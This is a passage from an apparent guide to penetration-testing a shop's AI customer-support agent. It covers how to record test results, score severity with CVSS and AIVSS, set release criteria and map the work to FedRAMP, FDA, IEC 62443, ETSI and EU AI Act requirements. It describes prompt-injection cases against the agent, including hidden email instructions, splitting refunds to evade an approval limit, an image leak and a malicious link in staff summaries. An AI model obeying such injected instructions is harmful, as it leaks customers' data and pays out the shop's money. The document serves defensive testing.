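The WhatsApp report is the most detailed, as each finding identifies the faulty component, describes how someone could exploit it and gives the result of the retest. It has less detail about controls that worked. The consultants confirm three general points, including that they found no sign that Meta had access to users' data during processing. But they don't link the 15 scenarios to the tests they ran, so if a scenario led to no finding, an outsider can't tell whether the controls stopped every attack or nobody had time to try one. Meta could have asked for a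 coverage table with a row for each scenario, including those where the consultants found no problems.

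## Recording results, deciding on release and testing again

The tester finishes his attacks on 19 November, and the shop fills in the results column of its coverage table. It wants an entry for every control in every row, even where nothing went wrong. In December the shop will use these entries to decide whether to open the agent to customers.

### Six outcomes

| Outcome | Meaning | What the shop records |
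|---|---|---|
| Held | Logged attempts reached the control, and all of them failed | Verification evidence |
| Held in part | The control stopped some attempts and missed others | Verification evidence for what it stopped, and an open item for the rest |
| Defeated | The tester got past or round the control and could do it again at will | An open item |
| Absent or not as described | The control is missing, switched off or different from its claim | An open item, and a correction to the control plan |
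| Untested | Nobody attacked the control, or no attempt reached it | An open item |
| New threat | The tester found an attack that the threat model lacks | An open item, and a new row in the table |

Verification evidence is a recorded result showing that a control held, with the version, conditions and effort of the test.

A control can fail against a threat even though its claim is true. C3, the refund approval rule, held every refund above £50 for approval, as claimed. But an attacker who asks for £49 at a time still takes the shop's money, so C3 counts as defeated. The shop records both facts to show that the code works but the rule needs changing.

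Owners of defeated controls often ask for the result to be recorded as "held in part" instead. The shop allows this only if the record states which attempts the control stopped and which it missed. C1, the injection filter, qualifies because its log shows that it withheld 160 of the 200 emails the tester wrote to get past it.

### When "no finding" is evidence

The shop treats the lack of a finding as evidence only if the tester's log lists the attempts, the system's own logs show that those attempts reached the control, and there is some reason to think they would have worked without the control. The usual reason is that the same attack succeeded with the control switched off.

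A hypothetical mistake shows why the system's logs matter. On 9 November, the tester sends 20 emails with instructions hidden in PDF attachments. No customer data comes back, so he marks the attack as stopped. The next morning, he sees in C1's log that the filter had found no text in any of the 20 files, because his software had saved each page as an image. Neither C1 nor the model had read the instructions. He changes the entry to "untested" and repeats the attack with PDFs that contain text.

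The shop applies the same rule to attacks he planned but dropped. If he had skipped the PDFs altogether, the result in that row would have been "untested", however well C1 did against ordinary emails.

### What a record contains

Evidence and open items need most of the same fields. These are two of the shop's records.

| Field | Verification evidence (invented) | Open item (invented) |
|---|---|---|
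| Threat and control | T1, C2 (reply address) | T2, C3 (refund approval) |
| Outcome | Held | Defeated, although the claim is true |
| Version | Email tool 2.3, with the model and standing instructions of 2 November | Payment rules 1.4, with the same model and instructions |
| Conditions | C1 on; false customer records | C1 on; false payment system; ordinary customer accounts |
| Effort | 200 emails in 40 versions, and 24 handwritten requests | 47 emails in one afternoon, after half a day of preparation |
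| Result | No reply left for any other address | 40 refunds of £49 paid without approval, £1,960 in total |
| Inside knowledge used | The email tool's code | The £50 limit, which an outsider could find by trial and error |
| Stored material | Text of every attempt; email log | Text of every attempt; payment log |
| Owner | The shop's engineer | The head of finance |
| Date | Lapses with the next release of the email tool | Fix due on 4 December |
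| Closes when | Not applicable | The payment system holds the fifth refund of £49 in a day |

The effort spent on an attack matters whether it succeeds or fails. A successful attack that took one afternoon is within reach of almost any fraudster, so it may be more urgent than one that took eight days and access to the source code.

People often argue about whether a problem has been fixed, so the last row gives a test that anyone can repeat. Without it, the head of finance could close the item by writing a new refund policy, and nobody could say whether that was enough.

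### The shop's results

| Threat (invented) | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | C1 missed some emails written to evade it, no reply left for a stranger's address, and an image leaked a customer's details | C1 held in part; C2 held; image removal absent |
| T2 | The agent paid 40 refunds of £49 | C3 defeated |
| T3 | C4 released no other customer's order | C4 held |
| T4 | One person published a help article | C5 not as described |
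| T5 | The provider refused load tests | Untested |
| T6 | Nobody tested the provider's model | Untested; accepted on contract |
| T7 | The agent copied a stranger's links into summaries for staff | New threat |

In T1, C1 withheld 384 of the 400 stored attacks (96%), so the claim made for C1 is true of that sample, but it withheld a smaller share of the tester's own emails. C2 worked against those emails and against every handwritten request. The leak came through the gap the reviewers had already recorded. The agent's reply went to the right customer, but an external image in it sent her home address to the tester.

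For T3, the tester sent 60 emails quoting other customers' order numbers and 30 requests directly to the database server. C4, the record filter, returned only orders belonging to the ticket's customer. The mail server also rejected all 12 emails with forged senders, which supports the assumption behind C2 and C4. The mail server will also reject emails from some genuine customers, whose email providers don't publish the records it checks.

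The T4 result surprised the shop because, before the test, the website had blocked its engineer from publishing an ordinary new article with only one approval. The tester marked his article as a "minor correction" to an old one and replaced the entire text, and the website published it without requiring a second person's approval. He used an ordinary employee's login, so the result doesn't depend on unrealistic access rights. He also submitted three articles in the normal way, and the two reviewers rejected the two blatant ones and approved the subtle one, much as the shop had predicted.

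T5 remains untested, although the engineer has confirmed that C6, the rate limit, refuses the 21st email in an hour. For T6, the handwritten requests suggest that a tampered model couldn't have obtained another customer's order for an attacker through C4, but could have paid out £49 refunds all day.

T7 came from the unplanned exploration. When a refund needs approval, the agent writes a summary for the support staff. The tester emailed an invoice containing a link, and the agent copied the link into its summary under the words "view invoice". The link led to a harmless page on one of the shop's test domains, and two of the three staff who read the summary opened it. The tester stopped there because the rules of engagement didn't allow him to collect passwords.

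A real attacker would have put a copy of the staff login page behind the link. The flaw in C5 would then have let the attacker publish a help article with just one stolen password. The shop records this connection in both findings, because neither looks disastrous alone.

### The federal chain of documents

The US government has long required a similar set of documents from companies that sell it cloud services. The company describes its system and controls in a system security plan. An independent assessor then writes a security assessment plan. According to FedRAMP's *Security Assessment Plan (SAP)*, the plan sets out the scope, methods, test plan and rules of engagement, includes an appendix for the penetration test, and both sides must sign it. The assessor reports the results in a security assessment report. The company then writes a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which lists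 the weaknesses it still has to fix.

| Federal document | The shop's equivalent |
|---|---|
| System security plan | Data-flow diagram and control plan |
| Security assessment plan | Coverage table and rules of engagement |
| Security assessment report | Results column and verification evidence |
| Plan of action and milestones | Open items |

FedRAMP is now replacing this chain. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* describes rules that took effect on 4 July 2026, most of which are to be enforced from January 2027. A short overview and a "Security Decision Record" replace the security plan, because FedRAMP considers a company's plans much less relevant to government buyers than what it decided and did. According to Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud companies, the company must keep this record current for every applicable rule and control. Certifications under the older scheme will remain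 active until at least the end of 2028, so buyers will see both kinds of document for some time.

FedRAMP's reasoning suits a buyer deciding whether to trust a finished system, but a tester still needs claims written in advance to have something to disprove.

FedRAMP has also dropped the POA&M, replacing it with a list of accepted weaknesses because, it explained, companies had mostly used POA&Ms to accept weaknesses for long periods. The shop could easily end up using its list of open items the same way. If an owner postpones a repair every month, the shop has accepted the risk without anyone signing for it. The shop therefore lets an owner move a due date only once. After that, somebody with authority must either accept the risk or insist on the repair.

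### OSCAL

With NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), teams write the older chain of documents in a standard data format that software can read, such as JSON. Iorga's *The Anatomy of OSCAL Models* shows how the documents connect. The security plan imports a selection of controls from a catalogue, the assessment plan imports the security plan, and the assessment results import the assessment plan. Open risks then pass into the POA&M.

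Importing a document means linking to it instead of copying it. If the shop copied C2's claim into four documents and later corrected one of them, a reader couldn't tell which version the tester had attacked. With links, the shop has only one copy to correct. OSCAL also requires a new identifier whenever the content of a file changes, so software can detect that a result refers to an older version.

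NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* can hold most of what the shop records. An assessment log gives the start and end time of each action. An observation can be evidence for or against compliance, so the shop can give a control that held its own entry. The assessor can mark a result as a false positive, adjust a risk, or identify a risk that has to remain for the system to operate. The assessor can also state when the results expire. For the POA&M, *Continuous Proactive Security with OSCAL* (Iorga, 2025) lists an identifier, the affected controls, details of the weakness, the status of the risk and the supporting evidence.

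The federal chain differs from the shop's method mainly in that it starts with a catalogue of controls rather than threats. An assessor could enter T7 in an OSCAL report as a risk, but working through the controls would not have prompted anyone to look for it.

A shop with seven threats can use a spreadsheet instead of OSCAL, as long as every threat, control and result has a permanent number and each result includes the version of the claim that was tested. A company that sells to US government agencies has more reason to invest in software for these records, although FedRAMP now asks mainly for simpler JSON documents and makes OSCAL optional in some cases.

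### Scoring severity

Testing companies usually rate each finding so that customers know what to fix first. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 came out in November 2023. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classes scores as low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 and above).

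CVSS 4.0 has four groups of measurements. Base covers the flaw itself, including how an attacker reaches it and what damage it does. Threat covers whether anyone is exploiting it, and Environmental covers how much it matters to a particular organisation. The fourth group, Supplemental, adds information without changing the score, according to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system.

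Most published scores use only the Base group, with the worst case assumed for the rest. The database supplies only Base scores, with the warning that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) explains that the label CVSS-B marks a score from Base measurements alone, while CVSS-BTE marks one that also includes Threat and Environmental measurements. A customer that receives a report with CVSS-B scores still has to add what it knows about its own business.

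The refund attack works over the internet, is simple to carry out, needs only a customer's account, and does limited damage to the accuracy of the shop's payments. These characteristics give it a CVSS Base score of 5.3, which is medium. The score would be the same for one £49 refund as for 40 of them, because CVSS has no field for money. It also has no field for the attack success rate, so an injection that works 7% of the time can get the same score as one that works 42% of the time. The Supplemental group includes whether an attacker could automate the attack, which matters a great deal here, but this doesn't change the score.

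OWASP's system for AI agents, AIVSS, starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March. The formula is:

AIVSS = (Base + uplift) × mitigation factor

uplift = (10 − Base) × (sum of ten agent factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

Each agent factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The shop gives its agent 1 for autonomy, because it pays small refunds without approval, and 1 for language, because text in an email can trigger a tool. It gives 0.5 each for tools, use of context, unpredictability, opacity and memory. The agent has a fixed identity, works alone and can't modify itself, so the other three factors score 0 and the total is 4.5. The threat multiplier is 0.97 because a working attack exists but no criminal is known to be using it.

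The uplift is (10 − 5.3) × 0.45 × 0.97 = 2.05. With no effective mitigation, the factor is 1 and the score is 7.4, which is high.

The mitigation factor gives the shop a reason to retest. OWASP allows the strongest reduction, a factor of 0.67, only for measures validated under realistic conditions. Once the shop has fixed the refund rule and retested it, the score falls to 4.9. Without the retest, the factor would be 0.83 and the score 6.1.

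AIVSS also has weaknesses. No control can reduce a score by more than a third, so a fixed check that makes an attack impossible gets no more credit than a well-tested filter. OWASP set that limit by consensus and calls it provisional. Small differences in judgement can also change a flaw's severity band. If the shop had rated two of the ten factors half a point lower, the unfixed refund flaw would have scored 6.9, which is medium. OWASP advises against averaging scores or reading meaning into decimals within a band, but it tells users to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2.

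AIVSS also puts most scores near the top of its scale. It rates seven of OWASP's ten worked examples as critical, while CVSS alone rates only three of the same ten that high. The examples all assume weak mitigation, so scores for real findings may be more spread out, but a team that rates nearly everything critical still has to decide what to fix first. Like CVSS, AIVSS has no field for the success rate or the money lost.

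Its most useful feature is the uplift. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant, and the uplift raises a CVSS score of 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP concludes that in such cases a team should reduce what the agent can do before trying to patch the underlying flaw. This advice applies to the shop's refund problem, because limiting the refund tool will help more than trying again to make the model ignore hidden text.

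OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method that produces an action instead of a number. A draft from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, has four outcomes: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate. For seven threats, this is probably closer to what the shop needs than a numeric score. The shop uses CVSS scores when it reports flaws to suppliers, who expect them, and sets its own priorities from the harm described in the threat model.

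### Updating the threat model

The reviewers add T7 to the threat model. In T7, the attacker is anyone who can email the shop, the path runs through the agent's summary to a member of staff, and the asset is that person's login. The reviewers also rewrite C5's claim and add the "minor correction" route to T4.

The shop designs a new control, C7, to deal with both T7 and the image leak. Software on the shop's server removes every image and link that points outside the shop's website, both from replies to customers and from summaries for staff.

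The reviewers then rescore the residual risks under a simple rule. A control that failed or that nobody tested earns no reduction.

| Threat (invented) | Predicted before the test | After the test | After fixes and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| T2 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| T3 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| T4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
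| T5 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| T6 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| T7 | Not in the model | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

T3's score never changes, but in October it was a guess and now it is based on a day of test attacks. T5's score doubles, although nobody found anything wrong, because the reviewers had assumed that C6 would make a flood unlikely and the test produced no evidence that it would. T2's likelihood stays at 3 after the repair because an attacker can still get a few small refunds. The repair limits only how much the attacker can take.

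### Release criteria

The shop's managing director signed the release criteria on 26 October, a week before the test. If she had waited for the results, the launch date would have influenced every judgement. Someone would have pointed out that £1,960 is less than a month's wages for the support employee the agent replaces, and the limit might have ended up at £2,000.

| Criterion (invented) | After the test | After the retest |
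|---|---|---|
| No known route sends one customer's data to anyone else | Failed (image leak) | Met |
| No one can take more than £250 in 24 hours without staff approval | Failed (£1,960) | Met (£196) |
| Every control for T1 to T4 exists and matches its claim | Failed (C5) | Met |
| No threat scores 10 or more | Failed (T1, T2, T4, T7) | Met |
| Someone with authority has accepted each remaining risk in writing, with an end date | Not yet | Met |

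The criteria about money and customers' data are more dependable than the score limit, which has all the problems of multiplying ratings. The shop keeps the limit mainly to catch threats like T7 that nobody had in mind when writing the other criteria.

OWASP recommends a more elaborate process than this. A committee should classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk, and high-risk agents should need deeper testing and a separate approval before release. A senior board above the committee would include the heads of security, legal, privacy and risk. A small company doesn't have those people, but it can still keep the essential rule that the developer who built the agent doesn't approve its release.

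If the agent fails a criterion, the shop may still be able to launch it with fewer tools. For example, if the refund repair had failed its retest, the shop could have launched the agent without the refund tool and had staff pay all refunds, which would have removed T2.

### Who may accept a risk

The decision to accept a risk should go to someone who controls what the shop could lose and who can refuse. That rules out the tester, who doesn't bear the loss, and the owner of the control, who would be judging her own work.

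| Remaining risk (invented) | Accepted by | Until | Ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2: up to £196 in any 24 hours | Head of finance | 30 June 2027 | Losses pass £500 in a month |
| T4: reviewers may miss subtle instructions | Managing director | 31 January 2027 | Anyone steals a staff login |
| T5: a flood of emails from many addresses | Managing director | 31 January 2027 | A flood occurs |
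| T6: tampering with the provider's model | Managing director | 31 March 2027, when the contract renews | The provider reports tampering or changes its terms |

The head of finance works out the possible loss before she signs. Her team checks refunds once a week, so a patient attacker could take about £1,372 (7 × £196) before anyone noticed. She accepts the risk on condition that the team checks daily for the first month.

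For T5, the shop reduces the risk before accepting it. It keeps the test's spending cut-off in the live system, set at £100 a day, and the engineer tests it by setting the limit to £1 and sending a few emails. A flood of emails can no longer produce a large bill, although it could still use up the day's allowance and leave genuine customers waiting for staff.

The managing director can't accept the risk from T1 in the same way. If an address leaks, most of the harm falls on the customer, who hasn't been asked to accept that risk, so the first criterion in the release table allows no exceptions. Data protection law may also limit which risks the shop can accept.

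A certificate held by the provider doesn't settle T6 either, because the assessor who certified the provider didn't know that the shop would let the model issue refunds. FedRAMP changed its vocabulary partly to correct a similar misunderstanding. Many people believed that a "FedRAMP authorization" accepted the risk for the entire federal government, but each agency has to decide for its own use.

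### Retesting the class of attack

The developer repairs C3 by adding a daily limit. The payment system now holds any refund that would take the agent's unapproved refunds for the day above £200. In the retest on 8 December, the tester resends the 47 emails from November. The payment system pays four refunds of £49, a total of £196, and holds the fifth, so the reported attack no longer works.

The tester checks whether the repair stops more than the reported example by listing the conditions the repair relies on and trying to break each one. The payment system has to add up refunds across customers, so he spreads them over ten accounts. It also has to update the total before considering the next request, so he sends ten requests at the same time. Both attacks stop at £196 in refunds.

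The total also resets at midnight. The engineer sets the test copy's clock to five minutes before midnight, and the tester gets four refunds before midnight and four after it. This gives him £392 in ten minutes, which is over the £250 in the release criteria. That afternoon, the developer changes the rule to count the previous 24 hours instead of the calendar day. The tester repeats all the attacks, and none gets more than £196.

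For C5, he tries the "minor correction" route again, then looks for other ways to change an article, such as restoring an old version or importing a file. For C7, he sends external images and links, and then a web address typed as plain text, because many email programs turn such text into a link. All of these attempts fail. Finally, he repeats one attack on each of the other tested controls, as the shop had planned.

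The shop keeps the November records next to the December ones. A reader who saw only the December entry for C3 would think the control had always worked and wouldn't know that the first repair had failed too.

### When evidence expires

Each piece of verification evidence applies to the version that the tester attacked. The shop decides in advance which changes end its validity.

| Change | Results that lapse | What the shop repeats |
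|---|---|---|
| New model version | Attack success rates for T1, T2 and T4 | The stored attacks, then half a day of new ones |
| New standing instructions | The same rates | The stored attacks |
| New tool | Any result that relied on the agent being unable to do what the tool does | A design review of the tool, then tests of any new threats |
| New data source | The conclusion that the tester tried every entry point | Injections through the new source |
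| New filter, or a new threshold for C1 | C1's results and any rate measured with C1 on | The stored attacks, then new ones written against the filter |

Results for fixed checks stay valid longer. C2's handwritten requests never involved the model, so their results still hold when the provider releases a new model, but not when the shop changes its email tool.

A new tool needs the most work because it can create threats that no existing test covers. If the shop let the agent change delivery addresses, a stranger could redirect a parcel without seeing the customer's data, and C2 and C4 would be irrelevant. OWASP's list of reasons to reassess an agent includes new tools, models, memory stores and outside connections. OWASP also advises teams to consider how components interact, as the shop had to with T4 and T7.

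The provider might change the model without telling anyone. If the contract allows it, the shop locks the model version it uses. Otherwise, it reruns a sample of the stored attacks each month and treats an unexplained difference in the results as a sign of a new version.

Test results also go out of date when nothing changes at the shop, because attackers learn new methods. The shop therefore accepts no result older than 12 months. Settings that software can check can be tested much more often. Schellman reports that under FedRAMP's new rules, a company in the most demanding class might have to verify some requirements every few hours, and one in a lower class monthly. No one could run a penetration test that often, but a program could check every morning for problems like the shop's rate limit, which was off for months because nobody looked.

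### Regression suites

A regression suite is a stored set of tests that a team reruns after each change to check whether anything that used to work has broken. The shop builds one from all of the tester's successful attacks, their variations and a sample of the failed attacks.

The tests of fixed checks go into one part of the suite. They include the 24 handwritten email requests, the 30 database requests, the refunds around midnight and the attempts to publish an article alone. They run in a few minutes without calling the model. The shop runs them before each software release, and a single failure blocks the release.

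The other part measures the model and C1, where a single failure may mean little. Sending each of the 40 versions of the T1 attack five times cost about £40 in calls to the model. The shop compares the results version by version. A rise in total successes from 14 to 17 could easily be chance, but if a version that failed all five times in November now works four times out of five, something has probably changed.

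The suite also needs harmless emails. Without them, a new version of C1 that withheld every message would stop every attack, and the shop wouldn't discover the fault until customers complained. The shop adds 300 ordinary enquiries, including some that look suspicious, such as one from a customer who writes "ignore my previous email".

After the retest, the shop retrains C1 on 20 of the tester's 40 versions and keeps the other 20 for the suite, so the suite still tests the filter on attacks it wasn't trained on. Each half includes at least one of the three successful versions.

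Because the suite contains only old attacks, the shop also budgets for two days of testing with new ones every six months and adds any that succeed to the suite.

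## What regulators and standards ask to see

The shop's managing director decides whether the test records are good enough. A company that makes insulin pumps or sells cloud software to the US government also has to satisfy people outside the company. Regulators and standards bodies have published what they expect to see, but few ask a company to show that its tests follow from its threat model. The testing requirements described here probably don't bind the shop, though its business customers or insurers might ask for similar records.

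### Medical devices in the United States

The most explicit request comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), dated 3 February, recommends that manufacturers submit a security risk management report. The report should let a reviewer trace a threat from the threat model through the risk assessment to the test results. FDA also suggests precise links from each element of the system diagrams to the related hazards, controls and tests.

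The shop's coverage table already does most of this. A reviewer could start at T1 (the theft of a customer's order), find C4 (the record filter), and then look up the 30 requests the tester sent directly to the database server. The shop would only have to add each threat's entry point on its data-flow diagram.

FDA asks for evidence that each control is adequate and that the controls work against the threats in the manufacturer's threat model. It lists penetration testing separately. A penetration test report should cover the testers' independence and expertise, the scope, the duration, the methods and the results. If an outside company did the testing, the manufacturer should send FDA the original report instead of a summary.

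The shop's records contain most of these details but leave out the tester's identity and independence from the developers. FDA doesn't ask how many times the tester tried each attack. Its guidance covers devices that contain AI, but the section on testing has nothing specific to AI. A manufacturer of a device with a language model could therefore supply everything on the list without reporting the attack success rate.

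The manufacturer should also assess every finding and give reasons for any it won't fix or will fix later. For a postponed fix, FDA asks when the manufacturer expects to release it, whether devices sold in the meantime will receive the update, and how long the update will take to reach them. The shop can skip the last two questions because it runs the only copy of its agent, whereas a hospital may have hundreds of pumps, some running old software.

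None of this guidance is binding. FDA uses "should" for recommendations, and a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law. That law, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, binds companies that apply to sell a "cyber device", which is a device with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. FDA counts a USB port as a way of connecting.

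Section 524B requires a plan for handling vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, a list of software components, and processes that give reasonable assurance of security. It doesn't mention threat models, so linking tests to threats remains a recommendation, even for cyber devices.

A manufacturer that ignores the recommendation still takes a commercial risk. FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption to resist a newly discovered threat. Its reviewers might ask for more test data, and if the data were inadequate, they would probably refuse to treat the software as equivalent to a product already on the market, so the manufacturer couldn't sell it by that route.

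FDA also disagrees with the shop's method of scoring each threat by multiplying likelihood by impact. FDA considers it impossible to work out the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. It tells manufacturers to assess exploitability instead, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness and by what technical means.

The objection is sound, and the shop's test records contain better evidence than its likelihood ratings. The record of the refund attack shows how little time the tester needed, and using it doesn't require guessing how many fraudsters will try. FDA adds that if a penetration tester can exploit a vulnerability, attackers will probably find it easier to exploit as the device ages.

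### Threat mitigation tests and penetration tests

Like FDA, an older standard for factory and power plant equipment separates the two kinds of test. Part 4-1 of the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2018), usually known as IEC 62443-4-1, sets requirements for how suppliers develop their products. These requirements run from threat modelling and secure coding to testing and updates, according to the *Security Lifecycles whitepaper* from ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the IEC 62443 standards.

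The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it compulsory. A supplier that claims to follow it has to meet its numbered requirements, four of which matter here:

| Requirement | Subject | The shop's nearest equivalent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| SR-2 | Threat model | The threats, data-flow diagram and assumptions |
| SVV-2 | Threat mitigation testing | Direct requests to C2 and C4 |
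| SVV-4 | Penetration testing | The open exploration that found T7 |
| SVV-5 | Independence of testers | An outside tester who didn't build the agent |

A threat mitigation test starts with a control and the threat it is supposed to stop. SVV-2 requires the supplier to check that each mitigation works as designed and to try to defeat it. The tester knows the expected result beforehand, so the control can pass. The 24 handwritten requests to C2, the reply-address control, were this kind of test.

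A penetration test under SVV-4 starts with the product. The tester looks for any weakness he can exploit, whether or not the threat model includes it, and he may combine several. The shop's tester would not have found T7, in which the agent copied a stranger's link into a summary for staff, by following any list of controls. But if a tester finds nothing, the result doesn't show which controls he tested or whether they worked.

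The two kinds of test also need different people. An engineer who knows how C2 works can write good tests for it and rerun them after every release. She is less likely to notice a route she overlooked when designing the system, so independence matters more in a penetration test. SVV-5 sets out, for each kind of test, how independent the testers must be from the developers.

In this guide, a penetration test includes both kinds of testing, since the shop's tester worked through the listed threats and also explored beyond them. A company that follows IEC 62443-4-1 should ask the tester to report the two sets of results separately. Otherwise, an assessor may find a long list of weaknesses and no evidence about the controls that held.

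SVV-2 is the requirement that connects the tests to the threat model. FDA asks for documents that show this connection, while IEC requires the supplier to do the testing that establishes it. A supplier could satisfy SVV-4 but fail SVV-2 if its tester explored the product freely for a month without reading the threat model.

A related part of the series, *CLC/IEC TS 62443-6-2* (2025) from the European standards body CENELEC, describes how to evaluate industrial components against IEC's technical requirements. The expected evidence includes a threat model, which helps justify which security requirements apply to the product. Evaluators also examine the design and test the component.

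### Europe's baseline for AI systems

IEC wrote its standard before companies connected language models to their email. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* deals with AI directly. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it as EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. It covers developers, the "system operators" who deploy AI, and the people who control the data. One company can have several of these roles. The shop is a system operator, and it is also a developer because it built the software around the provider's model.

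Both groups "shall" analyse threats and manage the risks, so this is mandatory for anyone claiming to follow the standard. They must repeat the work when they add or change a setting. If a developer finds a threat it can't resolve, it must tell the system operator, who can then include the threat in its own threat model. For the shop, this could be a warning from the provider that the model still follows instructions in a certain kind of hidden text.

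ETSI gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of AI attacks for the threat model. Data poisoning corrupts training data. The other two extract information about that data, such as whether it included a particular person's record. The shop's most serious threats come from indirect prompt injection, which ETSI mentions in its introduction but not in this provision. The examples aren't a complete list, and a company that treated them as one could miss the attack most likely to harm it.

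The ETSI standard requires developers to test systems before releasing them, and system operators to test before deployment with the developers' support. It recommends using independent testers with skills relevant to the AI system, and that developers share their findings with operators. It also advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and carry out new security tests.

No provision requires these tests to cover the threats in the threat model. A company could analyse data poisoning in January, pay for a week of jailbreak attempts in June, and meet both sets of provisions. ETSI comes closer to requiring a link between the threat model and the tests when human oversight is a control, because the company then has to verify the technical measures that support that oversight. The shop would have to check that C3 holds a large refund until someone approves it, although it wouldn't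 necessarily have to try several refunds of £49.

ETSI's baseline standard is voluntary. Estonia's standards body lists the laws that each standard supports, and its entry for this one is "None". A company therefore can't assume that following the standard satisfies the EU's AI Act. A buyer can still make it compulsory in a contract, which should also require at least one test for each threat in the agreed threat model.

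### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but its main testing requirements, in Articles 9 and 15, apply only to high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, education and medical devices. A model that ranks job applicants would usually count as high-risk, while a customer-support agent that answers questions about kettles probably wouldn't.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have controls against the threats of poisoned data or models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't explicitly require a penetration test.

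Article 9 deals more directly with the link between risks and tests. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system to find the most suitable measures for managing them. The provider must test before the system goes on the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. One such threshold could be "fewer than 1 in 100 of these attacks get through." However, Article 9 covers all kinds of foreseeable risk, and neither article requires a document that connects each attack to a control and a test.

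The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They must carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety. They must also protect their models and the servers they run on. These duties have applied since August 2025.

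The shop's provider may therefore have records of many adversarial tests. The shop should ask for the results, but they won't cover the shop's own database or tools.

### NIST's control for penetration testing

US federal agencies choose their security controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. Control CA-8 covers penetration testing, and it lets the organisation choose which systems to test and how often. NIST includes CA-8 in its standard set of controls for high-impact systems, where a failure could do severe damage, but not in the sets for moderate- and low-impact systems. Organisations other than federal agencies can adopt it voluntarily.

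Two additions to CA-8, called enhancements, require an independent tester and red-team exercises. In its explanation of the control, NIST also recommends agreeing on the rules of engagement before the test and matching them to the methods real adversaries are likely to use. This is close to threat modeling, but an agency could meet the wording of CA-8 without a threat model.

The catalogue covers threat modelling elsewhere, in SA-11, its control for developer testing, which has separate enhancements for threat modelling and penetration testing. An agency that wants to link the two has to select both enhancements and write the link into its contract. It could, for example, require the developer to test every control that the threat model relies on and to explain any that it leaves out.

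NIST also writes overlays, which adapt the catalogue to a particular kind of system by adding, removing or explaining controls. In August 2025, it proposed a series of overlays for AI, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI systems. The shop's agent would fit the overlay for single agents. An overlay binds an agency only if the agency adopts it or someone with authority requires it, so a contract should name the exact overlay and version instead of asking for "NIST's AI controls".

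### FedRAMP's rules from December 2026

FedRAMP's new rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities will become mandatory on 7 December 2026 for cloud companies that sell to the US government, whether they are seeking a certification or already have one.

FedRAMP had planned to make these rules mandatory in June 2027, but it brought the date forward after the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies on 10 June to fix vulnerabilities according to risk (FedRAMP, 2026). A company that isn't ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will notify every agency about the plan. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

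FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) gives penetration testing a much smaller role than FedRAMP's 2022 guidance did. It is one item in a list of suitable techniques that also includes scanning, bug bounties, threat intelligence and automated checks of controls. The rules don't list compulsory attacks or set out how a tester should justify leaving one out. A change dated 13 October 2026 in the preview version links the requirement to CA-8 and its enhancements for independent testers and red teams.

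Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP penetration testing requirements* interprets this as a move away from a separate, prescriptive checklist. The consultancy sells help with FedRAMP, but the wording of the rules supports its interpretation. The consultancy advises companies that remember the old list of compulsory attacks to check what FedRAMP now expects. Companies on the older route, Rev5, have particular reason to check because they still work from NIST's controls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) reports that FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027.

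The new approach gives a company more freedom to test the attacks that matter to its own service, but it gives a buyer less protection from a supplier that wants a cheap test. If a company drops the 2022 guidance, its contract with the tester should keep the guidance's rule that testers must justify every omitted attack.

FedRAMP's vulnerability rules don't mention threat models, but they require a company to keep checking that its systems and processes work as documented. If the company's Security Decision Record contains an out-of-date statement about a control, FedRAMP treats the statement as a vulnerability that the company must find and correct.

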